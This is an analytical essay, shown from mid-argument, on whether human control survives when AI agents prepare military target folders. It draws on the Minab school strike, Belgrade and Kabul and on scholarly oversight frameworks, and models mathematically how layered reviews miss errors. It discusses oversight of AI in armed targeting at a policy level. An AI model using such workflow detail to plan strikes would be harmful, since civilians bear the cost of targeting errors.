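Much of the work agents could take over, such as moving detections by hand between systems, involves no judgement. People also tire. In testimony to Congress, Stanley recalled that intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Woodcock and Dorsey's claim that friction "is not inefficiency" is too broad, because some friction is just retyping, which can introduce mistakes.

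This is a good answer for copying, formatting and fetching. It does not cover the questions in the table, most of which require someone to be suspicious of the evidence. It is also hard to tell which tasks are clerical. Searching a database sounds clerical, but when the agent searched for rocket stores, it also decided which buildings to exclude. An armed force that automated "only the clerical work" could unintentionally hand over the choice of targets.

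### Packages that people pass on unread

The critics' own leading case, the strike that killed at least 157 people at the school in Minab, shows that human decision chains also fail. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Sky documentary in which a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, says that records of facilities went years without review, although internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He says analysts routinely warned senior personnel, but the leadership considered the upkeep acceptable.

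Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the error, but argue that it moved the outdated data into operations faster and left fewer chances to correct it. That is plausible, but the accounts they cite do not show that a slower process would have saved the school. People had reportedly questioned its classification years earlier, but nobody had updated the entry.

Advocates of distributed control therefore cannot assume that each person in the process acts as a check. A board that approves forty targets in an hour with little scrutiny has given up its control, even if no software was involved. This objection weakens the comparison with the human chain, but it doesn't make the agent's package any easier to question.

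Minab also shows that an armed force could lose internal warnings by automating the work. Analysts noticed the stale records and gave their superiors a warning they could have acted on, which one of the analysts has since described in public. If an agent had maintained the database and treated old entries as sound, there might have been no complaint. An agent might leave a fuller log than a human team does, but the log would not identify anyone whose job it was to notice the school. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) similarly warns that AI can act as a "permission structure" for the targets it generates, one that may leave nobody accountable.

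### A person at every step

An armed force could instead let agents draft the work and keep a person at each step. The vetting officer would review the agent's check of the intelligence before the board saw the target, and the damage analyst would review the agent's estimate before the approver did. If these people can stop a target or send it back, control is still spread across the process, and the critics' argument in its basic form does not apply.

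Airwars' story shows how that could go wrong. People are involved throughout. An analyst confirms Christo's score, commanders sign off on the drone, and an analyst interprets what it films. But software has already translated, scored or labelled almost everything they rely on. Each person supervises a step, but in roughly the same position as the approver with the four-page package.

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts studied an older version of this problem in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They looked at air defence systems, whose operators have supervised automated targeting for decades. They argued that operators need to understand how the system works and what is happening around it, and must be able to scrutinise its choices instead of over-trusting them. In practice, automation had often left operators with a minimal role.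 This lesson applies more closely to urgent targets than to planned ones, because an operator may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while a vetting officer may have days to look at a warehouse. Bode later reviewed software that only advises, with Anna Nadibaidze and Qiaochu Zhang, in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024).

The argument for having a person at every step then becomes a demand about working conditions, and experiments on deference to machines bear on how much those conditions help. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from an American think tank, warns of misidentified targets "even where a human remains formally in control" and recommends better training and systems that people can monitor. Marijan asks for training, time, authority and institutional support. The vetting officer in the warehouse example would need the original phone call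 as well as the agent's summary, a few hours to work out who was speaking, and the power to hold the target back in the meantime.

The Pentagon wants options "within seconds", and an army that gave the vetting officer, the board and the damage analyst the hours they need to disagree with the agent would lose much of the speed it bought the agent for. If it kept the people but not the time, they would probably sign the same four pages and send them to the approver unchanged.

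## The case that control can be kept when agents do the intermediate work

Some scholars and officers think an armed force can let agents do the intermediate work and still keep control, because automation moves human control to other parts of the targeting cycle without necessarily reducing it. People would exercise more of their control before the agent starts, by setting limits on what it may do. They would spend the hours it saves on questions that need judgement.

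### Limits set before anyone acts

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, makes the most developed version of this argument. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody supervises or can recall after launch. He compares such a weapon to an office thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. Wood argues that the owner controlled the thermostat throughout and failed in a duty to the colleague.

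Wood's military example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The people who deploy it can rule out some unwanted attacks by keeping it away from building sites, launching it at night when farmers are off the fields, programming it to switch off after an hour, and requiring matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Wood borrows the writer Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

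Wood's argument is close to Roorda's about the last decision before launch, but it adds a test. A system is "will-extending" if its users already know what they want to achieve and understand the system well enough to foresee what it will do. A system fails the test if its users are incompetent, and Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

The weak point is how little Wood requires for control. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. That is a good account of whom to blame, but it does little to protect the people the bullets might hit.

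### Why Wood distrusts software that only advises

An officer might use the same reasoning to set limits for an agent that prepares target folders and then let it work. But Wood treats decision-support systems as the typical case of "will-offloading", in which people hand their judgement to a machine. He says this can happen even when humans make every decision to strike.

Wood's reason is that the user of the anti-tank weapon has to think through the whole engagement before launching it, while someone who receives a recommendation starts from the machine's answer, which influences all the thinking that follows. He considers the reply that an officer who sets a recommendation system's parameters is also deciding in advance, but rejects it because the analysts further down still see the machine's recommendation first.

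Wood accepts that such software can aid judgement or replace it, depending on its design and on training. Although he does not propose this, an armed force could also require an officer to define acceptable targets and evidence in detail before the agent runs, and the vetting officer to write down a view of the raw intelligence before seeing the agent's.

A second difference between weapons and agents is harder to remove. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot hit a town fifty miles away, but no similar limit stops an agent from counting one informant as two sources. People can restrict which buildings the agent examines and specify what evidence it must produce, but someone still has to find out whether that evidence is true.

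### What staff could do with the time

The operational argument is that agents would free people for that kind of work. Benjamin Jensen, a US Army reserve officer who studies military strategy, expects agents to take over much routine staff work, such as updating estimates. Staff could then ask more "what if" questions, he writes in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025). Agents could also play the enemy and vary a plan's assumptions, which would give commanders more options.

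In targeting, this could increase control. If agents prepared thirty folders instead of nine, each including the evidence against a strike, the approver could compare and reject more of them. Analysts freed from copying data could question a source or order another drone flight. But these gains depend on how the headquarters uses the saved hours. It could produce more targets or cut the staff, and Jensen himself wants smaller staffs.

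Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, compare three designs for such a staff:

- In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a few people and has its own agent. The intelligence agent passes likely enemy moves to the agent for artillery and missiles, which looks for targets and checks the stock of munitions. People review the results before they reach the commander.
- In the Relational Staff, rival teams of agents each produce a whole plan. The commander, or an officer acting as a "switcher", compares the plans.
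- In the Adaptive Staff, a small human team steers a planning agent, and other agents keep revising its plans as conditions change.

Three language models (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) scored the Adaptive Staff highest after judging how each staff design would cope with a Chinese blockade, missile strikes and a landing. Officers then discussed the outputs in three workshops of about ten people each. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". Their study compares model outputs and expert opinion, not working headquarters, so it cannot show whether a smaller staff would catch a misidentified building.

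The Pentagon's CDAO, which leads Agent Network, paid for the study, as CSIS discloses in its summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. Matthew Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells agents to the military and whose platform the team used. Both organisations have an interest in concluding that agents belong in headquarters, though that doesn't make the findings wrong. Military Strategy Magazine points out that arguments for agent-run staffs assume language models are suited to high-level planning, and to the art of war as well as its science.

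Jensen and Strohmeyer also raise a problem for their own argument. Soldiers often say that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, and they warn that staff who use agents may lose what they gain from the painful work of planning. Staff may then give a commander more options but understand each one less well.

### Checkpoints and built-in intent

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University in Washington propose a model for human involvement, in a personal capacity. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe five levels of autonomy and what each demands of people:

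- Level 1: the software gathers data and makes recommendations, and users must check its output.
- Level 2: it ranks options, and users must question its assumptions.
- Level 3: it carries out limited tasks, and people need set points at which to intervene and reviews they cannot skip.
- Level 4: it selects and acts within a defined mission, so designers must build in ethical constraints and lines of accountability.
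- Level 5: it directs its own actions in complex surroundings, and institutions must control it through testing and doctrine before deployment.

Annett and Giordano do not place a targeting agent on this scale. An agent that ranks buildings fits level 2, and one that also vets them and estimates the damage arguably reaches level 3. On that reading, the model mainly protects target development and capabilities analysis. They call for transparent outputs, decision logs that others can audit, and mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation. Whoever staffed a checkpoint could stop a target from advancing, but Annett and Giordano do not say which officer should staff it or where the thresholds should lie.

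*Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), published in Breaking Defense a week later by the same two authors, is less supportive of stopping the software to ask a person. It argues that final approval comes too late and that approving every intermediate step would be too slow. It says programmers should instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that guide the software throughout.

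They express this as a spectrum, A(ƒ), which sorts the agent's behaviour by how quickly it changes, from lasting objectives at the low end to quick reactions at the high end. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens or weakens each part, and the result, S(ƒ), is the system's actual behaviour. For a targeting agent, W(ƒ) might hold the permitted types of target fixed while letting the agent reorder its searches every few minutes.

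The mathematics is still at an early stage. The article defines S(ƒ) as the system's behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in a chart caption. It does not explain how to measure any of the three quantities. It is also unclear who could reject a particular target. If built-in intent replaced the checkpoints, the commander would exercise control mostly through the weights set beforehand. Built-in intent and checkpoints are compatible if the agent works freely within its limits and stops for human review when it reaches a threshold.

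Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues for human influence throughout the life of a decision rather than at a single point. Her position is very close to distributed control, though her argument starts from a concern with speed.

### Control at the point of use

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC developed a framework for autonomous weapons that puts more weight on the attack itself. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) ask who controls what, when and how. In their framework, the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack control the use of the weapon and its consequences in that attack. Control measures run from the first design study to the review after the strike, but the needs of the attack determine what the earlier stages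 must provide.

The framework describes three ways to exercise human control, which commanders would be expected to combine in most situations. People can limit the weapon's targets, area and running time. They can control the surroundings with barriers, warnings or exclusion zones. They can also supervise the weapon and veto a target, abort the task or switch the weapon off. The framework therefore most directly protects human control over mission planning and execution, and it gives the supervisor the power to stop an attack.

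One supervisor may not be enough. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely. It requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer, so a single drone with one payload would need three people. The formula does not apply to an agent, which has no vehicle and can examine ninety buildings at once. Boulanin and colleagues also warn that dividing supervision among several people can weaken control if their roles are unclear.

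They disagree with Wood on one important point, holding that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use. They also warn that if a person rubber-stamps the targets a machine selects, the weapon may in effect be autonomous. This applies to target folders too. If an agent picked the warehouse and the approver signed the folder without reading it, the two together would work much like an autonomous weapon, even if a pilot dropped the bomb.

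### Oversight before, during and after

Ilse Verdiesen's Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework covers more than the attack itself. It divides oversight into three periods and three layers: governance, the people working with the system, and the technology. Verdiesen filled the resulting grid with instruments the Dutch armed forces already use.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
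|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
| People and system | Rules of engagement | Forward air control | After-action report |
| Technology | Weapon control status | Guided missiles | Battle damage assessment |

Every cell is filled, but Verdiesen finds weaknesses in the top row. No independent institution monitors the targeting process as it happens. A military court can hold people to account only afterwards, and without independent monitoring an inquiry may struggle to confirm what happened. Lessons from the post-mission review also often fail to reach the next mandate, because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while individual states carry out the review.

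The framework is most useful for the assessment phase and the step from assessment back to new objectives. It mostly maps existing powers, so commanders would still be the ones able to stop an attack under way. Verdiesen recommends closing the feedback loop and adds a method called Glass Box, which turns abstract values into requirements an observer can monitor. "Protect civilians", for instance, might become a requirement to record who was last seen using a building.

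### The warehouse with a named owner for each phase

None of these authors designed a procedure for an agent that develops targets, but their ideas can be combined and tested on the fictional warehouse case, in which an agent counted one informant as two sources and missed both the food company and the caretaker's family.

Limits set in advance need to be written down. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which record human command and responsibility before an autonomous system is deployed. Each phase also needs an owner. War on the Rocks argues that an agent cannot be answerable for what it does, so commanders must own every authority and risk. In the table, one named officer owns each phase and can stop a target from moving on to the next.

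| Phase or check | Owner, who can stop the target | Safeguard | Source of the idea | Added for this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | Joint force commander | Written limits on targets, area and acceptable evidence | Wood; *Meaningful human command* | Limits on an agent's search instead of a weapon |
| Vetting | Vetting officer | Two sources with separate origins; the officer writes a view before seeing the agent's | Wood, on the harm done by seeing the machine's answer first | The whole procedure |
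| Validation | Chair of the validation board | The board also sees a sample of the buildings the agent ranked lower | American University, on wider options | Showing rejected candidates |
| Damage estimate | Damage analyst | The agent halts if nobody has confirmed who uses the building | Annett and Giordano, on checkpoints | The threshold |
| Final approval | The approver | A written reason, including the main doubt about the target | Annett and Giordano, on decision logs | A human reason beside the software's log |
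| Assessment | Head of an audit team outside the joint force, who can suspend the agent's use | Checks on accepted and rejected targets | Verdiesen, on independent monitoring and feedback | The sampling and the power to suspend |

Before the search, the commander's staff write that the agent may propose only rocket stores and may not treat missing records as proof that a building is empty. Twelve minutes later it proposes the warehouse. The vetting officer reads the raw reports before the agent's summary, notices the double-counted source and asks for a drone flight. The damage estimate stops because nobody has confirmed who sleeps there. After the flight finds signs of the family, the damage analyst sends the target back to be matched with a smaller bomb.

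The approver now receives a package that records who raised doubts and what those doubts were, although the agent still did most of the searching. But the workflow would fail if its screens hid uncertainty or made the software hard to override. Just Security warns that such flaws can make human intervention "more symbolic than substantive".

The audit team works separately from the people who run the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly separates a task layer from an oversight layer that monitors it and can intervene. The audit team compares the damage estimates for accepted targets with what investigators later find, and asks an analyst to study a random sample of rejected targets without seeing the agent's ranking.

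Such a sample can reveal a pattern but will miss many individual errors. If the agent wrongly passed over five of the other eighty-nine buildings, a random check of ten would have about a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Over several weeks of checks, though, the team might notice that the agent favours buildings with few active phones, including homes whose residents switch their phones off at night.

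### Cases that no limit foresees

Limits set in advance depend on what the people setting them can foresee. In Wood's example, an anti-tank weapon is safer to use at night because farmers are in bed, but this changes if daytime shelling forces them to harvest in the dark. Boulanin and colleagues note that a person's or object's legal protection can change quickly, so a target profile based on technical features cannot prevent unlawful attacks by itself.

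Wood would reply that every weapon carries this risk, since circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. The risk is greater with an agent, however, because a bullet is in the air for seconds, while an agent may apply last month's limits to thousands of buildings. The workflow reduces the problem by requiring evidence that a building may be struck, rather than allowing a strike unless evidence rules it out. A rule that requires someone to confirm who uses the building would have found the caretaker's family, whom a rule excluding buildings with known civilian tenants would have missed. Even that confirmation cannot protect a family that moves in after the drone leaves, so a late check is still needed.

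### Checks that use up the saved time

The other main objection is speed. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* warns that if an adversary lets machines run the whole process without human approval, human review could be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". The article applies this argument only to decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive.

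Developing a target like the warehouse can take a joint headquarters weeks or months, so even if the agent needs twelve minutes and people need a day, the work would still take far less time. The mobile launcher, however, may be gone in minutes, so the owners would have to settle most questions beforehand, as with NATO's matrix, and use the last minutes to confirm that it is the right launcher and that no civilians are near.

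The number of targets is a bigger problem than the time each one takes. At the Iran war's rate of about 340 strikes a day, vetting each target for three hours would take about 1,020 hours of work a day. That would require about 128 officers on eight-hour shifts, more than six times the size of the Scarlet Dragon cell.

Annett and Giordano acknowledge that checking a new tool can use up the time it saves, at least at first, and that this tempts armed forces to stop checking. Commanders may then judge success by whether the software's outputs agree with one another, instead of by what happened on the ground. To keep the checks, an armed force could strike fewer targets or employ more vetting officers. It could also rely only on limits set in advance for the simplest targets, such as a military radar in open desert, where the agent has few civilians to miss.

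## Whether several human reviews catch errors that one approver misses

Reviews by vetting officers, boards and damage analysts take time and staff, and they are worth having only if they catch errors that an approver would miss. Advocates of distributed control tend to assume they do. Ekelhof shows that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, but she does not measure how many bad targets they stop. Several reviews are safer than one only if the reviewers do not all make the same mistake.

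### How many errors get past five reviews

In a hypothetical example, five people review 100 target folders in turn, and each folder contains a serious error, such as a misidentified building. Each reviewer catches half of the errors that reach them, independently of the others. The first reviewer misses 50 errors, the second misses 25, and the fifth misses about 3. If the approver is the only reviewer, 50 errors remain.

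Now suppose that 30 of the 100 errors lie in a database that every reviewer relies on, and that no reviewer can detect them. Those 30 get through any number of reviews. If each review catches half of the other errors that reach it, one review reduces the other 70 to 35, and five reduce them to about 2. In total, 65 errors get through one review and about 32 get through five.

In general, if *s* is the share of errors hidden in a shared record, *p* is the chance that a reviewer catches any other error, and *n* is the number of reviews, the share of errors missed is *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding reviews reduces only the second term. In the example, going from five reviews to ten would lower the share missed from 32 per cent to 30. Correcting the database until it hid only 10 per cent of the errors would lower the share missed to about 13 per cent with five reviews.

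An armed force that drops four of its five reviews lets through sixteen times as many errors if the reviews were independent, but only twice as many if they all relied on the same faulty database. Even in the second case, it lets through 33 more bad targets in every hundred, so imperfect reviews may still be worth keeping.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors without sharing a database, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose each reviewer catches 90 per cent of the easier half of errors and 10 per cent of the harder half, or 50 per cent overall. About 30 per cent of all errors then get through five reviews, almost ten times as many as if the reviewers' misses were fully independent. Nearly all of these are hard ones.

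Adding reviewers may also make each one less careful. If five people each catch only 20 per cent of errors because they assume somebody else has checked properly, 33 per cent of errors get past all five. One approver who feels solely responsible and catches 70 per cent would let slightly fewer through, at 30 per cent.

Not every step in the targeting cycle counts as a review in this sense. During nomination and prioritisation, for example, staff mostly decide whether a target justifies the use of scarce weapons. Those who rank the compound against other targets usually assume that vetting has correctly identified it.

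### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. That July, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a House committee that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, about 300 metres away.

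The error arose during target development. A CIA officer had the target agency's street address but not its position on the map, and estimated the position from house numbers on a parallel street. The method came from land navigation, where soldiers use it to locate distant objects, but it is unreliable for addresses because numbers on neighbouring streets need not line up. The CIA then nominated the building for attack, which it did not normally do on its own.

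The later checks could have exposed the mistake by showing either that the building was not the arms agency or that it was an embassy. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and neither the maps nor the military and intelligence databases gave its new location. Staff at the US European Command compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made from the same target information, a check that Tenet described as circular. The no-strike list could not protect the building because the people who kept it had the wrong address.

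American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but according to Tenet, nobody who might have recognised the building took part in the review. One intelligence officer came to doubt that it housed the arms agency and told colleagues, including staff at the task force in Naples, but nobody senior enough to stop the attack heard about it.

The people who approved the strike believed they were bombing an arms agency. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reported that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

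China has not accepted that the bombing of its Belgrade embassy was an accident, and the detailed account comes from the US government, which carried it out. If Tenet's account is right, the reviews of the target were closer to one review than to several, and a more attentive approver with the same folder would probably have approved the strike too. The officer who doubted the target is better evidence for distributed control, because he came close to finding the error from outside the formal approval process.

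### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Pentagon acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day.

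Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, investigated the strike and presented his findings that November. US forces had intelligence that Islamic State planned another attack and would use a white Corolla. On the morning of the strike, Ahmadi's car, one of many white Corollas in Kabul, stopped near a place they associated with the group. Staff followed it for about eight hours and interpreted each new event as a sign of the plot. They thought a computer bag might be a bomb, and they mistook containers that probably held water for containers of explosives.

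Many people watched the car on video from several drones, but they all began with the same belief about its driver. Said blamed confirmation bias (the tendency to fit new evidence to an existing belief), errors in execution and poor communication. This differs from automation bias because people misread the video themselves.

Analysts outside the strike cell, the team running the operation, could have challenged the belief, but the two groups did not share enough of what they knew. Someone could also have rechecked the courtyard for civilians. Said found that the video showed a child about two minutes before launch, though he thought a viewer could easily miss this in real time. CNN reported that the CIA was also watching and warned that children might be present, but the warning came seconds before the missile struck, too late to stop it.

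The officer who approved the strike believed the car was about to attack the airport and that no civilians were nearby. Said found no violation of the law of war. He recommended better sharing of information between the strike cell and its supporting teams, a review of how staff check for civilians, and measures against confirmation bias, such as a "red team" whose job is to argue against the prevailing view.

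A red team adds another reviewer, but it helps mainly by starting from a different assumption. If six analysts already think the containers hold explosives, a seventh who has heard their reasoning will probably agree. A reviewer ordered to explain Ahmadi's day as an aid worker's errands might have asked who owned the building where he loaded his car.

The strike is a limited test of distributed control. Said described it as self-defence against an apparently imminent attack, so it went ahead without much of the work that precedes a planned strike. Ekelhof also leaves self-defence out of her argument. The strike is more useful for showing what happens when many people must judge the same pictures in a few hours.

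### The school in Minab

In the Minab strike, as in Belgrade, old information about a building seems to have passed through several stages. But the Pentagon has not published its investigation, so much of the account depends on anonymous officials.

The deaths are well documented. Airwars (2026) reported that at least 157 people, including 123 children, were killed when two missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February. The local prosecutor's final count was 156. Some early reports gave higher totals, such as at least 175 in The Intercept (2026). As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

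In March the military opened a formal investigation, which Michigan Public (2026) reported would include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that an officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted an initial version in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The findings do not appear to have been released by early December.

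#### Where the error entered

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's account of the investigation, reports that US intelligence databases still listed the site as military years after it had gained separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. At least some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. One likely reason is that US officers believed the site was a naval base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles (The New York Times, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*).

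Reviewers of the Minab strike could have identified the school from public sources, without a diplomat who had been inside the building. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Google Earth satellite images showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. Reuters found that the school had a website and years of online activity, in an article republished by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database went beyond mere negligence. The State Department rejected the mission's report as not credible.

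The layout may have misled a reviewer who looked only briefly. Most accounts say walls separated the school from the base, but an Associated Press assessment carried by Airwars placed both within the same walled compound. An outer wall around the whole site and an inner wall around the school would explain the conflicting descriptions. A reviewer who expected a naval base might have noticed only the outer wall.

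#### What the later checks missed

The databases gave reviewers no sign of a problem at Belgrade. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings from the targeting software. If so, the approvers knew that some of their information was old, but public accounts do not establish that they knew anything was wrong with the Minab site.

Fecteau, the US Army officer quoted earlier on command responsibility, writes in Global Security Review, without giving a source, that people validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. His account and CNN's could both be true if staff did some reviews with old images and skipped the recheck that the software prompted them to do. In the calculation, a skipped review has no chance of catching an error.

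The number of targets may also have made careful review harder. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was among them. Analysts had been preparing targets in Iran for years, so the school's entry may have been much older, and they would then have had plenty of time to check it.

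Looking at the site that morning might have helped. Parents told Airwars that they had half an hour or less between the first notice that the school was closing and the strike. Children and staff were still inside and some families were on their way, activity that an overhead camera might have picked up. No public account establishes whether anyone was watching.

#### Whether AI caused it

Officials changed their emphasis over the year. In March, people familiar with the inquiry thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one, according to a summary by Samaa TV. Investigators had looked at Maven and Claude. Fecteau also thought AI was an unlikely cause. By September, Bloomberg's sources were describing compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. In October, Bloomberg reported that the unpublished findings included overreliance on AI.

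These accounts are compatible. The database entry was wrong because people had not updated it, and that failure seems to have begun before the current software was in use. Staff could still have relied too much on software that presented the old entry as a current target. But the public evidence does not show which system they relied on, what it displayed, or whether an agent did any of the work. It supports the claim that AI may have contributed to the error going unnoticed, but not the claim that AI created the error.

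#### Learning from the strike

Assessment after an attack is also a review, though it can prevent errors only in later strikes. By early July, Central Command had not ordered the third stage of the standard damage assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They also said that only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders were still attacking targets in Iran.

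A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That may justify the delay in assigning blame, but it doesn't explain why officers still choosing targets could not learn which kinds of database entry had proved unreliable.

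### Which reviews are worth keeping

The safety of a strike depends less on how many people approved the target than on whether each of them could consult information that the others had not seen. In the warehouse example, the legal adviser was useful because she knew about the food company, which was not in any database. A second analyst reading the same intercepted call would have added less.

An agent can weaken the reviews even if the armed force keeps all the reviewers. Suppose five people remain but read the agent's summary instead of the original reports, and the share of errors that none of them can see rises from 30 to 50 per cent. About 52 per cent of errors would then get through, up from 32 per cent.

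But an agent could also improve the shared record. It could compare every database entry with recent images, search for a school's website and flag disagreements. People apparently never finished this work for Minab. Suppose it cut the hidden share to 10 per cent, and the agent also caught 80 per cent of the remaining errors before one approver caught half of what was left. About 19 per cent of errors would get through, fewer than the five human reviewers let through with the old database. Keeping those five reviewers alongside the agent would lower the figure to about 11 per cent. No public test shows whether any targeting agent performs this well.

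Reviews by several agents would not necessarily be independent. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same program and ran a million tests on them. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, even though the programmers had worked separately. Agents that run on the same language model and search the same databases probably have even more in common, so a second agent's approval of the first one's folder may add little assurance.

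The doubts also have to reach someone who can act on them. The officer who questioned the Belgrade target had no power to put it on hold, and the warnings over Iran reached commanders who could override them. An armed force could require a second officer, outside the chain of command seeking the strike, to agree before anyone overrides a warning about old data. This would slow only attacks on targets that the software had already flagged.

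### Civilian harm and the whole engagement process

Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses found that civilian harm depends on the whole engagement process, which is still the best broader evidence for the value of early work. Lewis also used classified military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011 to compare drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. In *Changing of the Guard* (2013), Lewis and Sarah Holewinski reported that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft.

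That is surprising if a long, close look just before the attack protects civilians, because drone crews can watch a place for hours without being shot at. Lewis and Holewinski pointed to training as one way to reduce the harm, which supports the view that a good camera and a human at the trigger are not enough.

The comparison is limited because commanders may have used drones against targets that were harder to identify or closer to civilians, and outsiders cannot check the data. The finding is good evidence against relying only on the last decision, but it doesn't show how many vetting officers an armed force should keep.

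### Errors that people catch before a strike

Belgrade, Kabul and Minab show how reviews fail but not how often, because all three are failures and investigators rarely examine anything else. In the first calculation, five independent reviewers stop 97 of 100 errors. The other 3 might lead to investigations, and each would describe five people who missed something obvious. Someone who read only those three reports could easily conclude that the reviews were useless.

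Counts of failed strikes are incomplete too. The journalist Azmat Khan studied more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria and visited many of the sites. The military found misidentification in only about 4 per cent of cases, but at the sites Khan visited it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Her sites were not a random sample of all strikes, but the gap suggests that armed forces often fail to recognise their own targeting errors afterwards.

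Neither NATO nor the United States appears to publish how many targets its staff reject at vetting or validation, or why. The closest thing to a public error rate is for a machine's suggestions. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred people whom a system called Lavender had marked as militants, and had judged it right about 90 per cent of the time. The figure comes from anonymous sources, and the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It also doesn't show how many of the people wrongly marked were removed by later reviewers.

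A count of rejected targets would be hard to interpret alone. A board might reject half its targets because the vetting is excellent, because the analysts are careless, or because there are not enough bombs. A useful record would include why the board rejected each target, who found the problem, and what source they used.

An armed force could learn more by having two teams review the same folders without seeing each other's notes. Suppose one team finds errors in 20 folders and the other in 15, with 10 folders in common. The second team found half of the folders the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the folders with errors. That puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they both missed roughly 5. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

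The estimate would be too low if both teams used the same faulty database, since neither would find the errors in it. To detect those errors, someone would have to check a sample of targets against a source outside the system, such as new imagery or a person who knows the location.

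## Whether an approver can check an agent's work in the time available

An armed force that gives the intermediate work to an agent and keeps one approver expects that officer to catch the mistakes that the vetting officer, the validation board and the damage analyst would have caught. Whether anyone can do that depends on how much time the officer has for each target, and on how well people find mistakes in a machine's finished work when they have enough time.

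### Minutes per target

The average review time per target is the number of approvers, multiplied by the minutes each one works, divided by the number of targets. Of these figures, US Central Command (CENTCOM) publishes only the number of targets. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 targets struck in the first 29 days of the war with Iran, or about 380 a day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives over 1,000 targets for the first day and 300 to 500 a day later.

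No public source gives the number of officers who could approve those strikes, so the approvers in this table are hypothetical. Each spends an entire 12-hour shift reviewing targets.

| Approvers per day | Time per target at 380 a day | Time per target at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5 | 9.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 | 19 minutes | 7 minutes |
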